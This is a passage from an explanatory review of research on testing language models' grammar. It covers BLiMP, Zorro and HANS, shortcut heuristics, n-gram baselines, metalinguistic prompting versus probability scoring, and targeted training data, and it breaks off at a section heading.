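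Vázquez Martínez and colleagues repeated the comparison with far less text, using transcripts of conversations with young children that contain roughly as much language as an English-speaking child hears by the age of six. BabyBERTa, a small Transformer, had been trained on the same transcripts. One of their 5-gram models counted words, and another counted parts of speech such as "noun" and "verb". Besides BLiMP, they used Zorro, a similar benchmark with 23 sets of pairs and a child's vocabulary. The table gives the average percentage of pairs each method got right.

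| Method | Zorro | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| BabyBERTa | 78.9 | 60.7 |
| 5-gram model of words | 63.4 | 50.7 |
| 5-gram model of parts of speech | 57.6 | 37.9 |
| Pairs that at least one 5-gram model got right | 83.4 | 68.3 |
| Hand-written rules, one per set | 94.0 | 84.4 |

At least one of the 5-gram models beat BabyBERTa on 11 of the 23 Zorro sets and 23 of the 67 BLiMP sets. This is a poor result for BabyBERTa, which should have learned more from the same text than models that only count word sequences.

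The fourth row of the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because it counts a pair as correct if either of two models is right. Two random guesses would score 75 per cent under that rule. The combined 5-gram models beat 75 per cent on Zorro but not on BLiMP, where the word model alone did no better than guessing. Word sequences from a child's input could therefore account for part of a good Zorro score, but hardly for a good score on BLiMP as a whole.

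### One template, a thousand pairs

Because each BLiMP set comes from a single template, a trick that works for one pair will often work for all 1,000. In four of the six sets on subject–verb agreement, the subject stands directly before the verb. In the other two, a second noun comes between them, but the subject is always the first noun in the sentence. A model could therefore pass by matching the verb to the first noun. The sets on reflexive pronouns are even simpler. In "Many girls insulted themselves", "themselves" could refer to only one noun.

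To test how well such tricks work, Vázquez Martínez and colleagues wrote a simple rule that ignores sentence structure for each set. For pairs like "The truck has clearly tipped over" and "The truck has ever tipped over", the rule is to choose the sentence without "ever", and it got every pair right in two BLiMP sets. In one Zorro set on islands, choosing the sentence whose third-to-last word is "the" is also always right. The rules were perfect on 14 sets in each benchmark.

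But the researchers wrote these rules knowing the answers, and nobody tells a language model which set a sentence comes from. Some of the rules also contradict each other. The correct sentence is the shorter one in some BLiMP sets and the longer one in others, so no single rule of this kind would score 84 per cent. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues do not claim that language models work this way. Their rules show that most of the sets, taken one at a time, cannot distinguish a model that knows the grammar from one that has learned a much simpler pattern.

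A simple model can match neural models even when the test sentences are more varied. One recommended collection has example sentences from a linguistics journal and a syntax textbook, covering 519 sentence types with eight hand-written sentences each. A 3-gram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, did about as well on this collection as the BabyBERTa models once its scores were adjusted for sentence length and word frequency. However, it was trained on 100 million words, many times more than the BabyBERTa models.

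### Averages that hide failures

BabyBERTa averaged 60.7 per cent on BLiMP, slightly better than guessing, but its scores on individual sets ranged from 14.9 to 99.9 per cent, and 17 of them were below 50.

The filler-gap sets that contrast "what" and "that", as in "Brett knew what many waiters find", show how this happens. In the sets where "what" and the missing object are far apart, BabyBERTa got 92.1 per cent of pairs right when the answer was "that" and 14.9 per cent when it was "what". The average, 53.5 per cent, looks like guessing, but the separate scores are what we would expect from a model that nearly always prefers "that".

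A score well below 50 per cent is often more useful than one near 50, because it means the model is consistently following a wrong pattern. On subject–verb agreement, BabyBERTa scored 60 to 69 per cent when the subject was next to the verb, but only 29.0 and 35.6 per cent when another noun came between them. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would show the same drop. Graichen and colleagues warn that BLiMP's composite scores give equal weight to very different cases and may hide differences in difficulty.

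### HANS: a test built to defeat shortcuts

Researchers who suspect a particular shortcut can build an adversarial test, in which that shortcut gives the wrong answer. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a well-known example, HANS, for natural language inference. In this task, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge".

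Models at the time learned the task from MNLI, a collection of almost 400,000 labelled pairs, and scored well on new pairs from the same collection. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the models were mostly checking whether the hypothesis reused words from the premise. They described three versions of this shortcut, which they called heuristics:

| Heuristic | Assumption | Right answer | Wrong answer |
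|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words. | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
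| Constituent | A premise entails any complete phrase or clause inside it. | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

Training on MNLI encourages a model to adopt these heuristics. In the training set, 2,158 pairs fit the lexical overlap heuristic and only 261 contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could learn these pairs as an exception.

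HANS contains 30,000 pairs. Each heuristic has five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, with 1,000 pairs per template. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that go together in any order, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis for being absurd, as it could with "The book read the student". They used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant kinds of sentence, so that unfamiliar verbs would not explain a failure.

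"Right for the Wrong Reasons" (McCoy et al., 2019) tested four models trained on MNLI to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One of them, BERT, scored 84 per cent on MNLI's own test. The paper's HANS dataset tests whether models rely on the heuristic that a sentence follows from any sentence containing all its words. On HANS, all four models were almost always right when the heuristic gave the right answer. When it gave the wrong one, they were right less than 10 per cent of the time in most cases, although guessing would give 50 per cent. BERT did somewhat better than the others on some templates, getting 39 per cent of pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor" right. But it got none right when the pair swapped subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

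People find HANS harder than MNLI, but they can do it. Crowd workers averaged 76 per cent, and three linguists who had not seen HANS before averaged 97.

BERT's failure is good evidence that it used the shortcuts on this task, but much weaker evidence that it could not tell a subject from an object, because it did well on tests of subject–verb agreement, which require that ability. McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT probably could tell the two apart, but that it had not learned from MNLI how the difference affects inference.

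### Learning the test

A model can also score well because it was trained on examples like those in the test. McCoy and colleagues retrained the four models after adding 30,000 pairs to MNLI that came from the same templates as HANS but did not appear in it. The models then did very well on HANS, except for one that ignores word order, which still failed where order matters.

To see whether the models had only learned the templates, the researchers left some kinds of sentence pair out of the added training data and tested the models on those. BERT managed some of them, but it got 0 per cent on passives where the inference is valid, such as "The lawyer was advised by the actor" and "The actor advised the lawyer". The added data still contained many passives where the inference is invalid, so BERT may have learned to reject every passive. The extra training also taught it something more general,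 since its scores on a separate test about comparisons like "The cat is not more nasty than the dog" rose sharply for short sentences and modestly for long ones.

BLiMP and HANS are on the public web, along with the programs that generate their items, so the text that companies collect to train language models may well include them. How much this helps a model probably depends on how it is tested. BLiMP contains "Aaron broken the unicycle" as well as "Aaron broke the unicycle", so training on it should raise the probability a model gives to both. Training on BLiMP would help more if a chatbot were asked which sentence is acceptable, because the benchmark also labels the acceptable one.

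Researchers can check properly for contamination only if they can search the training text. Otherwise, they can look for signs that a model has memorised the test items. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) gave GPT-4 and three other models the instructions that crowd workers followed to write SNLI, an older inference benchmark. The models' sentences had few words in common with the originals, so the models were not copying SNLI verbatim. A model could still have learned a benchmark's typical patterns without being able to reproduce its text.

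### Newer models and newer tests

HANS is now mostly of historical interest as a measure of what the best models can do. Only one of the 337 studies of grammar that Graichen and colleagues reviewed used it. Researchers also use it to test training methods. *UNMASK* (2026) still uses BERT, which after ordinary training on MNLI scored 84.6 per cent on MNLI and 52.4 per cent on HANS. On HANS pairs where the lexical overlap heuristic gives the wrong answer, it scored 9.5 per cent. A method that finds shortcuts automatically and trains the model to avoid them raised this to 54.3 per cent, though the result varied widely between runs. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) tests Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, on HANS after similar training. These scores measure what a model learns from MNLI, so they reveal little about a current chatbot, which was not trained on MNLI alone.

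Evidence for newer models comes from other inference tests. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) compares the accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model from Alibaba, across several datasets. The model tended to score higher on datasets with shorter sentences and more similar wording in the premise and hypothesis. This is consistent with the model using word overlap as a shortcut, but the datasets also differ in other ways, and shorter, more similar sentences may be easier.

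*Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) compares newer models with people on Hebrew inference. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the labels on 79.9 per cent of items and GPT-5.4 mini on 73.7 per cent, while two human annotators agreed on 82.9 and 89.1 per cent. Both models are small, and the strongest ones would presumably do better.

The datasets still contain shortcuts, even where current models may not need them. In the same study, simple classifiers that saw only the hypothesis had to predict whether an unseen premise entailed it, contradicted it or did neither. Random guessing would score 33.3 per cent, but the classifiers scored between 40.7 and 57.8 per cent on three Hebrew datasets. *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference test about Southeast Asian cultures, checked for lexical overlap instead. A program that only compared words scored 57.0 on F1, which reflects both missed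 answers and false alarms. Filtering the items reduced this to 39.7 on the hard version of the test but only to 54.1 on the normal one, which therefore remains nearly as open to the shortcut as the unfiltered items were.

In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, a reply to their critics, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) accept that earlier models often relied on misleading heuristics but argue that today's models do not rely purely on them. They point out that people can have long and coherent conversations with current models. A program that treated "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors" as equivalent could hardly do that. Even if they are right, shortcuts may still affect some answers, and we cannot tell how many from a good score on a test that contains shortcuts.

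### Unfamiliar words

Adversarial tests only detect shortcuts that somebody has thought of. BERT's results on HANS show that it did not judge inference correctly, but a model that passed HANS might be using some heuristic other than the three it targets, one that the templates happen to reward. A more general precaution is to test with rare, invented or oddly combined words, so that the model cannot have seen the sentences before. For example, GPT-2 correctly ranked "Flavorless sour thoughts dream angrily" above the same words in reverse order.

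Elliot Murphy and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models with an invented word. They told each model to pretend that "glart" refers both to a group of alien creatures and to the action of pleasing, then asked whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. They concluded from a set of such experiments that language models do not infer grammar as people do. Futrell and Mahowald found the question unclear even for professional linguists, since it does not say how the verb "glart" would be used. They tried it anyway on the latest versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer Murphy and colleagues had intended, and added that the answer might change if the verb did not take its subject and object in the same way as "please". Futrell and Mahowald do not generally recommend judging models by single questions like this.

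A model that answers correctly about unfamiliar words can't be relying on memory of those words, but it could still be relying on common sequences of parts of speech. The 5-gram model counts only these sequences, so replacing every noun with an invented noun would not change its counts. It still got 93.4 per cent of pairs right in one BLiMP set about islands, where BabyBERTa got 47.1 per cent.

### Removing the evidence from the training text

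Researchers can also remove every sentence that would directly teach a model a construction, train a new model on the rest, and test it on that construction. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) calls this filtered corpus training and applies it to many of the rules in BLiMP. For example, one filter removes every sentence whose subject contains a prepositional phrase, such as "the keys to the cabinet", and the model then has to choose the right verb after such a subject. Filtering had little effect on the grammaticality judgments of either Transformers or LSTMs, an older type of neural network.

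In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) used artificial text with no evidence to show whether verbs agree with the subject or with the nearest noun. Futrell and Mahowald describe the verb in this text as always directly next to the subject, but other words could come between them as long as the noun nearest the verb matched the subject in number. For example, the text could include "My zebra by the yak swims", because "zebra" and "yak" are both singular.

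They trained small Transformers from scratch on 50,000 such sentences, then gave each model a beginning such as "my zebra by the yaks" and compared the probabilities of "swims" and "swim". A model that made the verb agree with the nearest noun would score 0 per cent. The models scored nearly 100 per cent when the training sentences came in 120 types, where a type is a sequence of categories such as determiner, singular noun and verb. When the 50,000 sentences came in only 12 types, the models scored about 50 per cent and showed no preference between agreement with the subject and agreement with the nearest noun.

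A model that always made verbs agree with the first noun would also produce "swims" after "my zebra by the yaks". To test for this, Ahuja and colleagues scored every verb in the sentence, including those in relative clauses, which often agree with a later noun. Always using the first noun would get every verb right in 33 per cent of sentences, and the models did substantially better.

Their explanation for the difference between 120 and 12 types is that the models preferred whichever grammar gave the simplest account of the text. They wrote a grammar for each rule and gave it a score in two parts, one for simplicity and one for how well it predicts the training sentences. Both are log probabilities, so they add up, and the higher total wins. For the 120 types:

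- Agreement with the subject: −367 − 639 = −1,006
- Agreement with the nearest noun: −619 − 616 = −1,235

The nearest-noun grammar predicts the sentences slightly better than the subject-agreement grammar, but it needs 63 rules instead of 38 and so scores worse overall. With only 12 types, both score worse than a very crude grammar that lets any category follow any other (−172, against −203 for subject agreement). These results match the models' behaviour, but Ahuja and colleagues stress that this is a correlation and that they have not shown that the models contain such a grammar.

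The outcome also depended on details of the training. On a harder task, turning statements into questions, the language models averaged about 75 per cent over five training runs, with some runs reaching 100 and others scoring much lower. The researchers switched off some parts of one such model and were left with a smaller network that always followed the structural rule. When they switched off other parts instead, the remaining network always followed the simpler word-order rule. A model can therefore pass a test of this kind and still contain the word-order shortcut.

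In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) studied a rare English construction, as in "a beautiful five days", which is odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. They trained models on 100 million words of real English, roughly what a person might hear in childhood and adolescence. They found 2,448 examples of the construction in this text, about 0.02 per cent of the sentences and other utterances.

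The researchers tested the models on 2,027 examples that people had rated as clearly acceptable, after dropping four that appeared in the training text. Each example had four faulty versions. One put the adjective and numeral in the wrong order, and the others left out the article, the adjective or the numeral. A model had to score the correct version above all four, which guessing would achieve on 6.25 per cent of examples. They adjusted the scores for word frequency and length.

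Models trained on the full text got about 70 per cent right. When the researchers replaced all 2,448 examples with the same amount of other text, new models still got 47 per cent. N-gram models trained on the full text got 0 per cent, so short word sequences cannot explain either score.

The search for examples could have missed some, though in a final check it found 17 out of 18, and the one it missed was probably a typing error. Misra and Mahowald also trained models on text in which they had replaced 300 examples with a made-up construction such as "a ninety whopping pages". If a few hundred leftover examples were enough to teach a construction, these models should have learned the made-up one, but the results hardly changed.

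The models seem to have learned from related phrases. When Misra and Mahowald also removed phrases such as "a few days" and sentences such as "Five miles is a long way to go", in which a plural measure behaves like a singular, the rare construction became 36.5 per cent less probable on average. Removing a large amount of random text had a much smaller effect. However, part of the effect came from word frequency. After "a" or "an", adjectives are about 14.6 times more common than numerals, which favours "a beautiful five days" over "a five beautiful days" whatever a model knows about the construction. When the researchers evened out these frequencies, the rare construction's score fell, including for n-gram models.

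Filtered training rules out that a model remembers the construction it is tested on, but it doesn't show what the model learned instead. The model may have learned an abstract rule, or it may rely on partial similarities to other phrases that happen to give the right answer. The method is also practical only for models that researchers can train many times, which are far smaller than the models behind commercial chatbots. Still, the results are evidence against the claim that nobody could learn such a construction from indirect evidence, a claim that some linguists have used to argue that grammar is partly innate.

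### People rely on frequency too

Futrell and Mahowald argue that an effect of word frequency does not always mean a model lacks grammar. Frequency also affects how quickly people read sentences, how well they understand them and how they rate them. People also make errors like those that HANS was built to detect. In an experiment that McCoy and colleagues cite, some participants who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" said that Jerry had played the violin. The sentence does not say so, but it contains the words "Jerry played the violin".

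This is a good reply to the claim that a model cannot know grammar if frequency affects its answers, but not to the claim that a particular model relies on frequency or word overlap and little else. To settle the second claim, researchers have to look at how the model's errors are distributed. On HANS, crowd workers got 75 per cent right when the premise entailed the hypothesis and 77 per cent when it did not, so they were not following the heuristics. Nearly all of BERT's errors came when the premise did not entail the hypothesis.

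Using sentences from the linguistics literature, Vázquez Martínez and colleagues measured how much grammaticality judgments changed when only the words changed and the structure stayed the same. Word choice affected the neural models considerably more than it affected people. People's ratings varied by 0.288 standard deviations on average, and the models' by 0.451 to 0.554. These were all small or early models, but the larger and better trained ones varied more.

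## How can a model score badly on something it knows?

A language model may fail a grammar test because it has not learned the grammar. It may also fail because it misunderstood the question, or because the researchers turned its probabilities into a score in a way that hides what it has learned. Task demands are the abilities a test requires besides the one researchers want to measure. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), Millière and Charles Rathkopf warn against overlooking side factors like these when a model fails, a mistake they call auxiliary oversight.

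A low score can also be accurate but misleading. A model that has seen too few examples of a construction may not know the rule, but that doesn't show that no model of that kind could learn it.

### Asking a model about grammar

The simplest way to test a chatbot's grammar is to ask it whether a sentence is grammatical. Researchers call this a metalinguistic prompt, because the question is about language itself. To answer correctly, a model has to know the grammar, know what "grammatical" means, and be able to answer questions truthfully. In their 2025 paper on string probability, Hu and colleagues imagine a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical". It would know as much about sentence structure as any other model, but it could not answer the question.

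*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares direct and metalinguistic tests of models on the same items. The direct test of agreement compares the probabilities of "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". In the metalinguistic test, the researcher tells the model that these words begin a sentence, asks which word is most likely to come next, and compares the probabilities of "is" and "are" again. A model that could report its own predictions perfectly would give the same probabilities in both tests.

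Hu and Levy ran four experiments on six models, three versions of Google's Flan-T5 and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose the more plausible of two last words (such as "arrow" or "interview" after "The archer released the"), judge single sentences, and choose the better of two sentences. The grammar experiments used 390 sentence pairs from BLiMP and 345 from SyntaxGym, another benchmark. Hu and Levy wrote three kinds of prompt for each task.

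Comparing probabilities nearly always gave the best scores. One exception was the smallest Flan-T5, which predicted last words better when the prompt described it as a helpful writing assistant. Every model that did better than guessing on the grammar questions scored higher when given both sentences than when given one alone. The less a task or prompt resembled plain next-word prediction, the more weakly a model's answers correlated with its probabilities.

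Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a metalinguistic prompt cannot prove that a model lacks a grammatical rule. They suggest that the distinction between competence and performance could apply to models, with probabilities reflecting competence and answers reflecting performance. Katzir had argued that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence. He wrote that a person who makes an agreement error can notice it given more time, but that more time doesn't help a model. That was a fair description of models that have to answer immediately, but not of today's reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Hu and Levy had already noted that models sometimes correct their errors this way.

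Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024). They argue that the added demands of a judgment task can hide what smaller models know. If so, a researcher who tests models only by asking them questions could conclude that a larger model knows more grammar when it is just better at understanding the questions.

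*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) found that models with 70 billion or more parameters scored higher when asked about a pair of sentences than when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave them. Smaller models scored higher on the probability comparison. The study tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters on 670 BLiMP pairs and 378 pairs from *Linguistic Inquiry*. It used eight prompts and presented each pair in both orders, in case a model favoured whichever sentence came first. A low score on the probability comparison therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge either.

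The two methods also often fail on different pairs. Song and colleagues measured the agreement between them with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found a value of about 0.25. If a model gets 85 per cent of pairs right by each method, for example, the methods would agree on 74.5 per cent of pairs by chance, and a κ of 0.25 means that they agree on about 81 per cent.

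Song and colleagues then tested whether a model's answers are reports of its own probabilities. If they are, the answers should match that model's probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model. The models included versions of OLMo 2 that differ only in the random numbers from which training started. They used the 294 pairs on which at least 5 per cent of the models disagreed, since pairs that every model gets right cannot reveal a difference. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model. Even within one model the correlation was weak, never above 0.25. The result was the same when models had to choose the next word in Wikipedia articles, news stories, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words.

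Song and colleagues conclude that the knowledge a model uses to answer questions about language is real but distinct from the knowledge it uses to assign probabilities. They tested only open models and acknowledge that larger commercial ones might behave differently. When the models they tested call a sentence ungrammatical, that answer does not directly reflect the probabilities they assign to strings, so researchers who want to know those probabilities have to measure them.

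### Eighty sentences and three models

The best-known dispute about asking models for grammaticality judgments appeared in the journal *PNAS*. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatically correct. The models were two versions of GPT-3, davinci2 and davinci3, and the February 2023 version of ChatGPT. The sentences covered eight areas of grammar, with five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences in each, and every model judged every sentence ten times.

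The models were right 57.2 per cent of the time, slightly better than guessing. They answered "yes" to 74.7 per cent of the questions, although only half of the sentences were grammatical. Davinci3 answered "yes" 89.1 per cent of the time, accepting nearly all the grammatical sentences and rejecting fewer than one in five of the ungrammatical ones. The models were also inconsistent, and asking again did not make them more consistent. On average, 1.84 of a model's ten answers to a sentence differed from its most common answer, out of a possible 5.

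Eighty people, ten for each area of grammar, judged the same sentences ten times each. They did about as well as the models on grammatical sentences and much better on ungrammatical ones, and their answers became more accurate and more stable with repetition. Dentella and colleagues argue that fatigue and distraction can explain people's errors but not a model's, so a model that knows the grammar should be at least as consistent as a person. But the models' settings may explain some of the inconsistency. All three ran on default settings, which normally make a model choose words partly at random, so a model that gives "yes" a probability of 80 per cent will sometimes answer "no".

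A model might say "yes" to every sentence but more readily to grammatical ones, so a bias towards "yes" could hide an ability to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Dentella and colleagues checked this with d′, a statistic that measures the ability to tell two kinds of item apart separately from the tendency to say "yes". They found a d′ of 0.63, where 0 means no ability to distinguish. An unbiased judge with that figure would be right about 62 per cent of the time, so the bias explains little of the models' poor results on this task.

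Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied by testing the same constructions with probabilities. For each of the 80 sentences, they wrote a partner that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested, and counted how often davinci2 and davinci3 gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Both models did so for all or nearly all pairs in every area except centre embedding, in which one clause sits inside another. People had also done badly on these sentences, judging only 47.1 per cent of them correctly. The more improbable a sentence was relative to its partner, the less often people had accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3.

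Hu and colleagues also questioned some of the labels. Dentella and colleagues had labelled sentences with singular "themselves" ungrammatical, but many English speakers use it. They had also labelled "Gary still perhaps drives to work" ungrammatical, though 43 per cent of their own participants accepted sentences of this kind.

Finally, the people and the models had slightly different tasks. People pressed C for a correct sentence and N for an incorrect one, while the models could answer in any form. When Hu and colleagues gave the models the full instructions that people had seen, the bias towards "yes" disappeared in every model except davinci2. Davinci2 and davinci3 still did little better than guessing. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which Dentella and colleagues had not tested, did better than people, even by the disputed labels.

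Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) argued in *Reply to Hu et al* that judging people on single sentences and models on pairs overestimated the models. They looked for the probability cut-off that best separated the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones. The best cut-off classified 60 per cent of sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58 per cent for davinci3, about the same as the 59 and 56 per cent the models had scored when asked whether the sentences were grammatical. This is a weak argument, because long sentences and unusual messages also have low probabilities, so no cut-off would work even for a model with perfect grammar.

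Their group had a better objection to how Hu and colleagues counted the models' answers. Some replies were neither C nor N. Hu and colleagues left out "The teacher is going to teach a lesson on the Civil War" and counted "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as C. If such replies count as errors, people were more accurate than davinci2 and davinci3. The group also suggested that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 might have done well because the test sentences were already online. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this, since the training text is not public.

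The group also denied that judging sentences is a demanding task, since people find it extremely easy. But it may still be hard for a system trained mainly to continue text, and the two replies above suggest that davinci2 and davinci3 sometimes did not understand the task.

Dentella and colleagues showed that three models could not reliably say whether a sentence was grammatical, but Hu and colleagues showed that two of those models still gave the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability. The wrong answers were therefore poor evidence that these two models had not learned the distinctions. Linguists who treat people's judgments as evidence about their grammar, and not as the grammar itself, should treat a model's judgments the same way. Leivada and colleagues can still argue that a system that can't recognise an error when asked differs from a human speaker in an important way,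 and that was true of davinci2 and davinci3.

### How scoring changes a result

A researcher who compares probabilities doesn't need the model to understand a question, but still has to turn the probabilities into a score. Dentella and colleagues mention "I ate an apple" and "I eated an apple" as sentences that any adult speaker can tell apart. Suppose a model's vocabulary has a token for "ate" but not for "eated", so it has to process "eated" as "eat" followed by "ed". With invented probabilities, written as base-ten logarithms, the scores might be as follows.

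| Sentence | Each token | Total | Average per token | First token of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I ate an apple | I −2, ate −3, an −1, apple −1 | −7 | −1.75 | −3 |
| I eated an apple | I −2, eat −2.5, ed −2, an −1, apple −1 | −8.5 | −1.70 | −2.5 |

The model's result on this pair depends on how the researcher compares the two sentences, even though its knowledge is the same each time. The model gets the pair right if the researcher compares total probabilities, because the grammatical sentence is about 32 times more probable. It gets the pair wrong if the researcher compares the average per token, because "eated" spreads its low probability over two tokens. It also gets the pair wrong if the researcher compares only the first token of each verb, because "I eat" is a good way to begin a sentence.

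Researchers average log probability over tokens because totals favour short sentences. A grammatical sentence may have a lower total than its ungrammatical partner only because it is longer. If the two sentences have the same number of tokens, the total and the average always rank them the same way. The two sentences in a BLiMP pair have the same number of vocabulary items, but a model may still split them into different numbers of tokens.

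The choice of scoring method may change a model's score on a whole benchmark by several points. In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) compared the probabilities of whole sentences and report that Llama-3-8B got 83.4 per cent of BLiMP's pairs right. Wang and colleagues averaged over tokens and got 78 per cent for its successor, Llama-3.1-8B. The models differ, but the newer one is unlikely to know less English grammar.

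Some models need a different scoring rule. Flan-T5 learned to fill in missing stretches of text, so Hu and Levy hid each word of a sentence in turn and added up the log probabilities of the hidden words. This total differs from the probability of the sentence because the model sees the words on both sides of each gap. A comparison between Flan-T5 and GPT-3 therefore partly reflects the difference in scoring rules.

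A model's score on questions also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 when asked about "Every child has studied" and 0.7 when asked about "Every child have studied". If the researcher takes the more probable of "Yes" and "No" as the answer, the model accepts both sentences and gets one wrong. If the researcher compares the two probabilities of "Yes", the model ranks the pair correctly. Hu and Levy used the first, stricter rule to calculate accuracy on single sentences, which may partly explain why the models did worse on them.

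Instruction tuning also changes the results. Davinci3 is davinci2 with further training on human feedback. In Dentella and colleagues' tests the two were about equally accurate, at 55.6 and 59.0 per cent, but davinci3 answered "yes" far more often, 89.1 per cent of the time against 60.0. The extra training seems to have changed how the model answers without improving its judgments. Instruction tuning can change string probabilities too. Song and colleagues found that the probabilities of a base model and its instruction-tuned version were less alike than those of two models trained from different random starting points, so a chatbot's score can't be taken as its base model's score.

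OpenAI has stopped providing the probabilities of arbitrary words for one of its GPT-3.5 models. When a commercial model like this one gives a wrong answer, researchers cannot check the answer against the model's probabilities.

### Too little of the right text

Models generally do worse in languages with less digital text. Graichen and colleagues analysed 1,557 accuracy scores from 76 studies in 113 languages, leaving out BLiMP and similar benchmarks. They graded each language's digital support on a five-level scale, which reflects how many datasets and language-processing tools exist for it. After controlling for model type and area of grammar, they found that accuracy rose by about 7 percentage points with each level. If every step has the same effect, accuracy is more than 25 points higher in the languages with the most support than in those with the least.

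Low scores in a poorly supported language are probably often accurate, since a model that has read little of the language may not have learned its grammar. But Graichen and colleagues did not vary the amount of training text, and poorly supported languages differ in other ways. For example, models tend to split words in these languages into more tokens, and researchers have fewer resources for checking the test sentences. Also, 77 per cent of the scores for agreement came from one study.

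Renduchintala and Bhatia tested the effect of training text directly. They trained a small GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters, on 100 million tokens of web text. It got 74.8 per cent of BLiMP's pairs right overall but scored below 50 per cent on nine of the 67 sets. They then trained new models on the same amount of text, with 1 per cent of it replaced by documents written by another language model. Each document contained a sentence of the kind one of the nine sets tests, with about 3,000 such sentences for each set. As a control, they trained a model with the same amount of generated text that was not aimed at any set.

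The table's last column shows, for each set, the best score among the eight models whose added text targeted a different set. All figures are percentages of pairs.

| What the set tests | Web text only | Untargeted text added | Targeted text added | Best with text for another set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ever" after "only" | 20.9 | 17.0 | 69.4 | 45.4 |
| "There" with words such as "every" and "most" | 23.4 | 12.6 | 51.8 | 21.8 |
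| "What" or "that" before a distant gap | 23.8 | 24.6 | 41.2 | 33.3 |
| "Ever" in questions | 30.8 | 25.2 | 44.2 | 38.3 |
| Reflexives placed first, as in "It's herself that Karen blamed" | 37.2 | 44.7 | 78.9 | 50.8 |
| Islands: clauses used as subjects | 40.4 | 31.3 | 52.2 | 49.5 |
| Islands: echo questions | 45.3 | 44.6 | 63.2 | 55.9 |
| Islands: joined clauses | 46.5 | 40.7 | 62.4 | 56.2 |
| Reflexives after a relative clause | 49.0 | 50.4 | 46.0 | 51.9 |

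Targeted text raised the score on eight of the nine sets, but three sets, including the one that did not improve, stayed below 50 per cent. Renduchintala and Bhatia conclude that the main obstacle in the eight sets was a shortage of examples, not a limit of the model's design. For reflexives placed first, 30 example sentences raised the score from 37.2 to 72.3 per cent.

Training on more ordinary text helped much less. A GPT-2 model trained on 100 times as much web text scored only 36.2 per cent on that set. Llama-3-70B, trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, scored 49.6 per cent, well below the small model trained on targeted text.

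The evidence is strong for three of the sets, the only ones on which the targeted model beat all eight other models by more than 20 points: "ever" after "only", "there" with "every" and "most", and reflexives placed first. It is weaker for the others, because scores on a set moved a good deal even when the added text had nothing to do with it. On islands in which a clause is the subject, for example, the targeted model scored 52.2 per cent, and a model with added text about "ever" in questions scored 49.5. Beating all eight models is a strict test, but Renduchintala and Bhatia report only one score per condition, so we can't tell how much the scores would change in a second training run.

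It is also unclear what the improved models learned. Renduchintala and Bhatia generated the added sentences from the same templates that define BLiMP's sets. Training on thousands of sentences such as "Only the guests that Mary invited would ever complain" should lead a model to assign higher probability to sentences with that structure, whether or not it learns which words allow "ever". McCoy and colleagues faced the same problem when they added sentence pairs from HANS's templates to a model's training data. A better test would use sentences with a different structure that depend on the same rule.

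A shortage of examples probably doesn't explain low scores on "ever" in questions, because questions such as "Has Mary ever complained?" are common in English. The set pairs them with faulty statements such as "Mary has ever complained". A model may assign statements a higher probability than questions at the start of a text, which would lower its score regardless of what it knew about "ever".

The experiment shows that a model with GPT-2's design can learn to make the right choices on some of the sets where GPT-2 scored low. After a small change in what it read, such a model got most pairs right on six of the nine sets.

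### When failure is good evidence

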